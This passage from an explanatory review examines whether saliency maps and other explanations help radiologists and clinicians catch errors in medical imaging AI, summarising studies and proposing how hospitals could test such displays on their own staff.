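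The results for individual findings fit this explanation. For the convolutional network, enrichment did better than guessing in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site, while the margin did so in 14. For the transformer, enrichment did better than guessing in none of 23 combinations, and the margin did in 18. Differences in the labels may also have contributed. Software had extracted the training hospital's labels from written reports, so some of the flags counted as wrong there were probably right, whereas in Hanoi five radiologists had agreed on each label.

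A hospital could use either margin or enrichment to choose which half of the flags to keep. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the widest margins would have reduced that to 42%, and keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have reduced it to 50%. At the training hospital, keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have been slightly worse than keeping every flag.

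### Missed findings and thresholds

A saliency map shown only beside a flagged disease can't help when the model misses the disease and raises no flag. Both models missed a far larger share of cases of some diseases at Stanford than at the training hospital. Chapagai and colleagues kept the thresholds they had set at the training hospital. The convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to 0.8% at Stanford, or one case in 121, and the transformer found none. The convolutional network's sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 41% to 14%.

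The convolutional network could still rank these patients well, with an AUROC above 0.82 for both findings. Its scores had shifted relative to the threshold, and resetting the threshold on a sample of local cases would correct this. The transformer's sensitivity for partly collapsed lung, however, improved from 50% to 70% at Stanford.

Enrichment was somewhat informative about missed findings. When the convolutional network missed a finding, its map was usually more concentrated on the chest than when it correctly raised no flag. In these misses, the evidence of disease was strong but fell short of the threshold. Most of them can already be identified from the margin, because their scores lie just below the threshold.

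When the researchers refitted the detector's weights with labelled cases from each site, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. These are the best results for maps in the study. A hospital would need labelled local X-rays to get them, and Chapagai and colleagues think it would do better to use those cases to reset its thresholds. Refitting the weights did not improve the detection of wrong flags at any site.

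The study has a serious limitation, because the researchers scored the maps with a formula instead of having radiologists judge them. Enrichment measures whether the attribution lies in the chest, so a highlight on the wrong lung scores as well as one on the diseased lung, though a radiologist could tell them apart. The researchers also suggest that other measures, such as disagreement between map methods, might work better than enrichment. Some figures for single findings rest on very few cases, such as ten lung lesions at Stanford. The study is strong evidence against an automatic alarm based on whether the highlight is in the chest, but weaker evidence about what an attentive reader could learn from the maps.

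### Cues that nobody suspects

A highlight in the right place is also poor evidence if the model uses the wrong property of that place. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hip fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. The scanner affects the whole image, so a map has no specific location to highlight. Features like this are called spurious cues because they predict the answer in the training data without any real connection to it.

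To test whether saliency maps reveal such cues, Adebayo and colleagues trained models on images that contained them. They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands from which a model estimates the stage of bone development. In each training set, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to images of a single class.

They confirmed that a model had learned the cue with what they call the spurious score:

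1. Take images that don't contain the cue and that the model does not assign to the cue's class.
2. Add the cue to each one and run the model again.
3. Count the share of images that the model now assigns to the cue's class.

A model counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 85%, and as normal if its score was below 10% for every cue and class. The researchers then computed maps for both kinds of model and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity to the ideal map for tagged images, where 1 means identical.

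| Images and model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, model relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, model ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, model relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, model ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the model relied on it. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the resemblance was slightly stronger for the model that ignored the tag. In the later watermark experiment, maps also marked the watermark when the model did not rely on it.

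When the images did not contain the tag, the maps gave no useful warning. The maps of faulty and normal models differed, often considerably, but two training runs of the same network can also produce different maps, so someone who didn't suspect the tag would have no reason to connect the difference with it. Even researchers who knew about the blurred background found it hard to detect.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 out of 5, whether or not they had been told about possible cues. The only group that rejected the model had been told about the cues and used TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names. A user who relies on a saliency map still needs to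 encounter an image with the cue and recognise that the cue is irrelevant, although *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some of these failures have a mathematical explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from certain attributions. The theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear, so it is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it. A method is complete, as before, if its attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

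Suppose a radiologist wants to know what would happen to the score if one part of the image changed a little. The theorem says that the attribution alone can't reliably answer this. An example with one pixel shows why. The pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the baseline is 0, and three models all give a score of 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the pixel's actual brightness:

- Model A's score rises to 0.5 at a brightness of 0.6 and then stays level.
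- Model B's score rises to 0.7 at a brightness of 0.6 and then falls, passing 0.5 at 0.8.
- Model C's score rises to 0.3 at a brightness of 0.6 and then climbs faster, passing 0.5 at 0.8.

A complete method has to give the pixel an attribution of 0.5 in all three models. But brightening the pixel slightly doesn't change A's score, lowers B's and raises C's. The attribution depends on the whole path from the baseline, while the radiologist is asking only about what happens near 0.8.

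Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many inputs. Take any rule that uses the attribution to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the image, such as whether it is sensitive to a watermark. In the worst case,

chance of a correct "yes" + chance of a correct "no" ≤ 1

A coin toss also gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the rule can't guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem requires the baseline to lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black picture usually does. The models under consideration must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the image and another way farther from it, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

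Attributions may be more informative for ordinary trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict how small changes to an input would affect the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images all five methods were about as good as guessing. The image tests concerned single pixels, whereas a radiologist looks at regions. The theorem also applies to groups of inputs, but the experiments don't show how well the methods would do on a region the size of a lesion.

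Despite the theorem, a plain gradient still correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, and all the methods work if the model is a weighted sum. A user who knows more about the model may also be able to rule out some of the behaviours that would produce the same attribution. A later work, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), proves a separate limit on rankings of closely related inputs.

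The most practical alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues considered a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output can't change faster than a set rate. They calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful dependence on the watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. At 100 runs a second, that takes just over three minutes.

### How developers use maps to find shortcuts

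Saliency maps have worked best for developers looking for faults in a model. Adebayo and colleagues cite two well-known examples. In one, LIME maps showed that a model recognised wolves by the snow in the background. In the other, a model relied on the watermark on the horse photographs. A map of a single image could have suggested either shortcut but, as the false alarms show, couldn't have confirmed that the model used it.

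A developer can confirm a suspected shortcut with an experiment. Suppose the developer of the X-ray tool checks the maps for several hundred wrong flags and finds that many highlight the word "PORTABLE", which the machine prints in the corner. The model might be using the word as a shortcut, because portable X-rays are often taken of patients too ill to leave their beds, who are more likely to have lung disease. Or the maps might highlight the word only because it stands out, as the watermarks did.

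The developer could take 400 unflagged images from the X-ray department, add the word "PORTABLE" to each and run the tool again. If the tool now flags 350 of them, it is almost certainly responding to something about the added text. If it flags only 12, the suspicion was probably wrong. The developer should also test the same images with a meaningless word of the same size and brightness, in case any added text changes the tool's output. If the meaningless word produces just as many new flags, the tool is reacting to the text's appearance and has not learned to link "PORTABLE" with disease.

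The developer could also remove the word from the 800 portable images and test the tool on them again. If the error rate fell from 26% to 15%, the developer would know that the word caused much of the tool's weakness on those images. If it stayed at 26%, the cause would be something else, perhaps the brightness of the images.

Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who use a map in this way to choose images that contain the suspected cue and to compute the map for the class that the cue favours. Both steps require the developer to already suspect a particular cue. That suspicion can come from maps of many cases, a list of the model's errors, or a comparison of slices.

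A false alarm does the developer little harm, because the experiment will reveal it. A radiologist with one X-ray and one map usually cannot run the experiment, so a misleading highlight can affect the diagnosis before anyone discovers the problem.

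## What happens to people's decisions when they see saliency maps

Only experiments with people can show whether Chapagai and colleagues' formula missed something that an attentive reader learns from a map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Thirty-seven of them covered attribution methods, which include saliency maps. Most studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight to have a low risk of bias.

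The table shows their count of the results, limited to studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Favourable | Mixed | No effect | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness for clinical work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The top three rows mostly record opinions. A "favourable" result for trust means trust rose, whether or not that trust was warranted. Opinions about understanding can also be wrong. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, participants often overestimated how well they understood what the AI showed them.

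The encouraging results in the decisions row could come from the AI's answers rather than its explanations, because many of these studies compared clinicians working alone with clinicians who had both. The safety row covers studies of whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong outputs. Only two of the six found a benefit, and both tested explanations other than saliency maps, based on similar past cases or on arguments for and against a diagnosis.

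### What a map adds to the AI's answer

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, measured the effect of the saliency map separately from the effect of the AI's answer. They asked 35 neurosurgeons, most still in training, to classify the tumours in 25 brain scans as glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or lower-grade glioma. For each scan, the doctors first gave their own answer. They then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, and finally saw a saliency map and could change their answer again. The researchers computed the maps with SmoothGrad, which they chose because it did best of 16 methods on their test of faithfulness.

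The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and the saliency map. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The AI alone was right on 88% of the scans, and adding a doctor did not significantly improve on that.

Jin and colleagues also published counts of how often the doctors and the AI were right or wrong on the same scan, which let readers separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

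| Share of doctors' answers that were correct | Alone | With AI's answer | With answer and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right (670 decisions) | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| When the AI was wrong (89 decisions) | 56.2% | 47.2% | 48.3% |

The AI's correct answers helped the doctors, and its wrong answers misled some of them. The map made almost no difference in either case. After seeing it, the doctors changed 13 of 759 answers, nine for the better and four for the worse. Jin and colleagues think this happened because the maps included no reasons and didn't describe clinical features that could help a doctor recognise a wrong answer.

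Two features of the design weaken this result. The doctors had already answered twice before they saw the map, and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. The AI was also wrong on only three of the 25 scans, and the researchers question the reference diagnosis for one of those three. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the map affects overall accuracy than of how it affects doctors' ability to catch the AI's errors.

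Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, included more AI errors. They asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces, including six chosen because the AI had classified them wrongly. All the geneticists first answered without help. Then 18 saw only the AI's prediction, while the other 13 also saw computed DeepLIFT maps and scores for the importance of the eyes, nose and mouth.

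When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 19.0 percentage points among the geneticists who saw only its prediction and by 14.6 points among those who also saw saliency maps. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.3 and 20.5 points, respectively. The differences between the groups were small compared with the variation among participants. When the AI was wrong, confidence dropped slightly more in the group with maps, so the maps may have raised some doubts, but that group was misled about as often as the other.

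### When the map shows that something is wrong

Maps might fail to help because most of them look sensible even when the AI is wrong, as they did in Chapagai and colleagues' study. In a 2023 experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues tested a more favourable situation, where the faulty models' maps highlighted obviously irrelevant places.

According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each assessed nine patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written descriptions, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was present. They saw two cases without AI, six with an AI prediction and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a map with each prediction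 and 231 to see the prediction alone.

Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. The researchers had trained a network to recognise age from X-rays and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its computed map highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine instead of the lungs. Low density in those bones is a sign of age.

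Without AI, the participants were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that level, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The maps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased predictions, and this improvement was not significant. Jabbour had expected participants to notice that the model was using the wrong part of the image and to stop relying on it. Most of the loss came from false alarms, where participants diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

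This is strong evidence against counting on a map as a safeguard, because the map showed the clue and people still followed the prediction. However, it comes from an online survey of clinicians who treat patients, not radiologists, who might interpret a map better. The participants also had only a few cases to learn what a suspicious map looks like.

Radiologists did no better in an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, where 92 of them made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues discuss the experiment but left it out of their count because the researchers had made the maps by hand. A faulty algorithm therefore can't explain the result. The experiment shows how radiologists respond to a highlighted picture, but not how well any real map method works.

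In another study from the review, Nagendran and colleagues tracked physicians' eye movements and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Maps may not prompt people to check an output, because someone who sees nothing odd about it has little reason to examine the map closely. The neurosurgeons were more likely to ask for an explanation when they disagreed with the AI, but that can't help when a doctor and the AI make the same error.

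More detail can also make decisions worse. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed help with breast cancer diagnosis, starting with the AI's output and later adding maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians' diagnoses were less accurate with the more detailed displays than with the simplest one. Those displays combined several kinds of information, so the maps may not have been the only cause.

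### Use in two emergency departments

Experiments with test cases leave out the time pressure and interruptions of real work. Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, surveyed 45 emergency physicians who used an AI tool with real patients at two Californian hospitals early in the pandemic. The tool coloured each point on a chest X-ray by the probability of pneumonia there. The physicians filled in 202 surveys, each about one X-ray, and in 41 of them (20%) they reported that the tool had contributed to their decision. Most often it had influenced treatment, further tests or how long the patient stayed in the department. Several physicians said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the tool, and that some of these tests were positive.

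Ud Din and colleagues wrongly describe the same study as a test of Grad-CAM in which physicians did not change their decisions. The coloured overlay was the model's output, a probability for each pixel, and not an explanation computed afterwards from a separate prediction. One in five responses reported an effect. But the study had no comparison group and did not check whether the decisions were right, so it can't show whether the tool made care better or worse.

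The review also reports that the geneticists were highly satisfied with saliency-based explanations, whereas Sümer and colleagues found that they welcomed the predictions but were sceptical of the explanations. The review's counts are therefore only a rough guide, and its classifications of individual studies need checking against the original papers.

### Where maps have helped

The best evidence in favour of saliency maps comes from outside medicine. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested whether people understood a model by asking them to predict its answers, rather than to classify pictures correctly. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks.

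In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some saw computed saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw a map of the new pictures. A control group studied with maps that marked visually striking areas and had nothing to do with the model. This group shows whether any coloured picture would help, perhaps by making people pay more attention.

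The task had three versions. In the first, a model told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow. In the second, a model distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which most people can't do. In the third, a model often confused two species of fox. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the last round, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Maps seen while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
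|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three rounds, SmoothGrad was the only one of six methods that helped significantly with both the dogs and the leaves. Grad-CAM was the most useful for the dogs. No method helped significantly with the foxes, the task closest to an operator's need to understand when a model fails.

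Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image the model used, but not what about that part mattered. If the map highlights the snow behind a husky, the viewer can guess the rule at once. But if it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters. In their data, maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. This is discouraging for chest X-rays, where the same patch of lung may show pneumonia, fluid or a harmless shadow.

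They also found that methods with better scores on the deletion test were no more useful to people, and may have been less useful. A hospital therefore can't assume that a map that passes technical tests will help its radiologists.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) summarises two favourable results with medical professionals. Prinster and colleagues (2024) found that radiologists who received local explanations based on features of the image were more accurate, and more receptive to the AI's advice, than those who received explanations based on typical examples. Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and that experienced experts did not benefit significantly.

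Prinster's result is a reason to prefer one kind of explanation to another, but it does not show that radiologists do better with a local explanation than with the AI's output alone. Being more receptive to advice also helps only when the advice is right. Gaube's result makes sense if explanations help less experienced readers notice things they would have overlooked. But these readers may also be the easiest to mislead, as they were in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment.

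Kraft and colleagues tested eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. Participants who used the AI to check their finished work were about 30% better at finding individual awakenings when they saw explanations with the AI's answers than when they saw the answers alone, though the work took longer. The explanations included confidence scores and the decision threshold as well as DeepLIFT attributions, so the attributions may have contributed little. The study also used electrical signals, not pictures.

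*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much larger improvement. Three radiologists reviewed 912 images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. But people usually read an image faster the second time and may notice things they missed before, so the study can't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of a second look.

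Much of the disagreement among these studies comes from their different baselines. Improvements tend to be large when the comparison is with no AI or with a first reading of the same images, and small or absent when both groups see the same AI output and only one sees a map. Results also depend on the task. Colin's participants used maps of many pictures to learn a model's general rule, much as a developer does when checking a model for shortcuts, whereas a radiologist must decide whether one output is right.

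A map that only makes people agree with the AI more often will seem helpful in any test where the AI is usually right. This could explain the 1.5-point gain from maps of the standard models in Jabbour's experiment, or the maps may have drawn attention to real signs of disease. Distinguishing between these explanations requires separate results for right and wrong AI outputs.

### Testing a hospital's own operators

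Because the results depend so much on the readers, the task and the AI, a hospital that wants to display maps should test them on its own staff. The main comparison is between the output alone and the output with a map. A test of the X-ray tool could work like this:

1. Collect images with reliable answers, for example from follow-up scans or a panel of specialists who have not seen the tool's output.
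2. Randomly divide the images into two halves for each radiologist. Show the tool's output with every image, but add the map for only one half.
3. Vary which half comes first, and make sure that every image appears with a map for some radiologists and without one for others. Nobody should read the same image twice.
4. Present the output at the same moment as in daily work. If radiologists normally see the flag before they read the image, they should see it first in the test.
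5. Record the radiologist's answer, the time taken and whether the tool was right.
6. Report the results for right and wrong outputs separately.

The hospital could add a third condition with a meaningless map, as Colin and colleagues did. This map could be a fixed highlight over both lungs. If radiologists agree with the tool as much when they see the meaningless map as when they see the real one, the real map probably persuades them without informing them.

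The test must contain enough wrong outputs. If the AI system is 92% accurate, a random sample of 100 images will contain about eight errors, though chance could easily make it as few as three or as many as 13. If 20 radiologists each read half the images with maps and half without, eight errors would yield only 80 readings of wrong outputs in each condition. If the radiologists caught 50% of the errors without maps and 35% with them, the 95% interval for that 15-point difference would run from about zero to 30 points, so the hospital could barely tell whether the maps did any harm.

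Using portable images would be a simple way to get more errors. The tool is wrong on 26% of them, so 100 would contain about 26 errors and yield 260 readings per condition. The interval would then run from about 7 to 23 points. The true intervals would be wider in both cases, because readings of the same image, or by the same radiologist, are not independent.

The hospital could instead add known errors from its earlier test of 10,000 images. But if it adds too many, the radiologists will notice that the tool is often wrong and become more suspicious than they are in daily work. About one error in four, as with the portable images, is a reasonable compromise.

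Adding errors also distorts the overall accuracy, so the hospital should recalculate it for the tool's normal error rate. In the geneticists' experiment, a third of the AI's outputs were wrong, and accuracy rose by only 5.6 points with the predictions alone and 3.1 points with the maps. If the AI had been right on 92% of the photographs and the geneticists had reacted in the same way, accuracy would have risen by 15.8 and 11.8 points, respectively.

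### Why the overall figure is not enough

Suppose the hospital runs the test and finds that maps make radiologists agree with the tool more often. When the tool is right, agreement rises from 80% to 90%. When it is wrong, agreement rises from 50% to 65%, so the share of its errors that radiologists catch falls from 50% to 35%. Because the question is simply whether an image shows disease, a radiologist who disagrees with a wrong output gives the right answer. At 92% accuracy, the radiologists' overall results are:

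without maps: 0.92 × 80% + 0.08 × 50% = 77.6%

with maps: 0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 35% = 85.6%

With the maps, radiologists reading 10,000 images would accept 920 more correct outputs but miss 120 more of the tool's 800 errors. The maps do more harm than good if an uncaught error does more than about 7.7 times as much harm as rejecting a correct output. Reporting only the previous two figures would make the maps look like a clear success.

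Radiologists who accepted every output would be right on 92% of the images, which is better than either result. In this example, the radiologists reject too many correct outputs, and the maps improve overall accuracy by making them reject fewer. The maps don't help them tell correct outputs from wrong ones, because then agreement would rise for correct outputs and fall for wrong ones.

The overall result also depends on the slice. The next table applies the same rates of agreement to groups of images from earlier examples.

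| Images | Tool is right | Radiologists right without maps | Radiologists right with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92% | 77.6% | 85.6% |
| Portable | 74% | 72.2% | 75.7% |
| Flagged | 60% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Portable and flagged | 17% | 55.0% | 44.2% |

The benefit disappears when the tool is right on 60% of the images, because the 10-point gain on right outputs then balances the 15-point loss on wrong ones. On flagged portable images, most of which are false alarms, the maps would lower accuracy by almost 11 points. Agreement would probably vary between the groups, so the hospital should measure it in each group that matters.

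The hospital should decide before the test what result would make it turn the maps off, for example a fall of more than five percentage points in the share of errors caught. Otherwise it may be tempted to keep a popular feature because overall accuracy improved. The decision should not depend on radiologists' opinions of the maps.

If the hospital keeps the maps, it should repeat the test after some months. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to rely on the AI or gradually stopped looking at its explanations.

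## Choosing evidence for a single case and combining the three levels

A hospital that switches off its saliency maps still has to decide what to show radiologists about the image they are reading. It can use a single number to compare the options, which include the tool's confidence, a warning that the image is unlike the training data, similar past cases, counterfactuals, named clinical findings and measurements.

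### How often the evidence appears on wrong and right outputs

Evidence helps an operator catch errors only if it is more common when the system is wrong than when it is right. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = share of wrong outputs with the evidence / share of right outputs with the evidence

If the ratio is 1, the evidence has no bearing on whether the output is right. A higher ratio is a reason for more doubt, and a lower one is a reason for less. To use the ratio, start with the odds of an error in the slice, which are the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of right ones:

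odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the hospital reviews its 800 portable test images and counts a margin below 0.1 as small. It finds a small margin on 60% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones, so the ratio is 3. For an image with a small margin, the odds of an error rise from 208/592, or 0.35, to 1.05, so the chance of an error rises from 26% to about 51%. Counting the images gives the same result. About 125 wrong outputs and 118 right ones have small margins, so about 51% of those 243 outputs are wrong.

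A wide margin appears on 40% of the wrong outputs and 80% of the right ones, so the ratio is 0.5 and seeing one lowers the chance of an error to 15%.

If the saliency map looks plausible on 85% of both wrong and right outputs, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a plausible map leaves the chance of an error at 26%. An implausible map also leaves the chance at 26%, because implausible maps appear on 15% of both.

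Evidence with a high ratio is of limited use if it is rare. A warning that appeared on 10% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones would have a ratio of 5 and raise the chance of an error to 64%. But it would appear on only 21 of the 208 wrong outputs.

The hospital also needs enough wrong outputs to estimate the ratio. With 208 wrong outputs, the ratio of 3 has a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 3.7, so the chance of an error after a small margin is between 46% and 56%. If the hospital had only 40 portable images, 10 with wrong outputs, the interval would be about 1.2 to 7.2, and the chance of an error could be from 30% to 72%.

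### Confidence and unfamiliar images

The margin takes no extra work to produce, because the tool has already computed the score. Operators may find the margin easier to use as calibrated confidence, a percentage adjusted so that, for example, about 80% of outputs with 80% confidence are correct. To calibrate the tool, the hospital can group past cases by score and replace each score with the percentage of outputs in its group that were correct.

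Calibrating on all images together can mislead. Suppose that, among the other 9,200 images, 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones also had small margins. The tool would then be right on 79% of all images with small margins, so it would display 79% confidence on portable images with small margins, where it is right only 49% of the time. The hospital should calibrate each weak slice separately if it has enough cases.

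In the tests at three hospitals, the margin predicted errors only modestly, but better than the location of the highlight did. In the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, confidence scores also slightly improved people's decisions.

People may follow a confidence figure even when it is uninformative. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims or do more research. The researchers chose the claims so that the AI's stated certainty was unrelated to whether it was right, which gives high certainty a likelihood ratio of 1. Participants still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

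A confidence of 50% can have two causes. The model may have found nothing relevant in the image, or it may have found strong signs in both directions. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, separate the two with a network that assigns an amount of evidence, e, to each class. For two classes:

T = (e₁ + 1) + (e₂ + 1)

probability of class 1 = (e₁ + 1) / T

vacuity = 2 / T

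Vacuity measures the lack of evidence. If both amounts are 0, T is 2, the probability is 50% and the vacuity is 1, the maximum. If both are 40, T is 82 and the probability is still 50%, but the vacuity is only 0.02. In the first case, a radiologist might have the X-ray repeated. In the second, another image of the same kind would probably not help, but a colleague's opinion might.

Jeong and colleagues also map where evidence is missing or conflicting. These maps are saliency maps too, so they need the same tests. The researchers evaluated the method on sets of images, which does not show whether it helps operators. The network learns how much evidence to assign, so it could assign plenty to an image unlike anything in its training data. Warnings can also be a nuisance if the tool gets most unfamiliar images right, as might happen after a harmless change of machine.

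### Similar cases and counterfactuals

To find similar past cases, software converts the new image to an embedding and retrieves the closest images with confirmed diagnoses. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) used chest X-rays and patient records to calculate how much such examples could contribute to a decision about a biopsy. An example by itself carried more information about the disease than a LIME or SHAP explanation. All three carried far less than the X-ray and records, so examples can't replace reading the image. The calculation assumed an ideal decision-maker, and real readers may use examples less well.

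The results with clinicians are mixed. Ud Din and colleagues describe one study in which accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when clinicians saw similar cases. In another, readers saw prototypes, which are typical examples the model has learned, and became more confident in the model's predictions, whether right or wrong.

Similar cases can reinforce an error if the software retrieves only images that received the same prediction. A better display would show the ten closest images regardless of prediction, each with its confirmed diagnosis and whether the tool was right. If the tool was wrong on six of the ten, the radiologist has a reason to doubt it, though ten cases give only a rough estimate of its error rate on similar images.

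A generative model usually produces a counterfactual for an image by altering the picture slightly until the system's answer changes. In the largest study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 118 non-experts rated counterfactuals above LIME and LRP for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those ratings don't show whether counterfactuals help people catch errors.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that counterfactuals and LIME give too little ground for overturning a decision. For example, when a bank's model refuses a loan, a counterfactual may show that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income were higher. This tells the applicant how to get a different decision, but not whether the refusal was a mistake.

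They identify three better grounds for contesting a decision: an input value is wrong, the decision left out evidence that should have overturned it, or equally good models give different results for the case. Operators can look for the same things. A radiologist might find that the X-ray belongs to another patient, or that the shadow also appears on last year's scan and is a harmless scar.

### Findings and measurements that operators can check

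Some models first predict findings with clinical names, such as "fluid at the base of the lung", and then compute their answer from those findings. A radiologist can check whether the fluid is there. Ud Din and colleagues describe a test of this approach for ultrasound in pregnancy, with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The clinicians considered the outlines of body structures useful in 72.4% of cases.

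Usefulness ratings don't show whether an explanation improves decisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which seeing a model's named findings made people agree with it more often but didn't make them more accurate. Their agreement rose and fell with the model's accuracy only when they could correct the findings. A radiologist should therefore be able to change "fluid: yes" to "fluid: no" and see the model's new answer.

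A tool can also provide a measurement. If it reports an enlarged heart, it could draw lines across the heart and the chest and give the ratio of their lengths. The radiologist can see within seconds whether the lines are in the right place. But a correct measurement can still lead to a wrong conclusion, because hearts tend to look larger on portable X-rays.

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, tested checkable evidence with ophthalmologists. Their network screens images for early signs of diabetic eye disease. It scores small patches of each image separately and averages the scores, so the highest-scoring patches contribute most to the output. About 95% of the patches it highlighted contained damage that ophthalmologists had marked, compared with 66% for guided backpropagation on a standard network.

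Six ophthalmologists, three of them authors of the paper, then judged images on which the network was right 75% of the time.

| What the ophthalmologists saw | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 61.1% | 15.2 s |
| Image, prediction and confidence | 75.8% | 15.9 s |
| Image, prediction, confidence and highlighted patches | 78.6% | 11.7 s |

The patches made the ophthalmologists significantly faster, but the further rise in accuracy could be due to chance. On images the network got wrong, the researchers detected no effect on accuracy. Each condition included only 15 such images, or 90 readings, so the study could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points.

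The patches will probably also be of little help with errors. When two clinicians examined 30 confident false alarms, the patches usually did contain abnormalities related to the disease, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis.

The table suggests when to choose each kind of evidence. Any of them should still pass a test with the hospital's own operators.

| Evidence | Choose it when |
|---|---|
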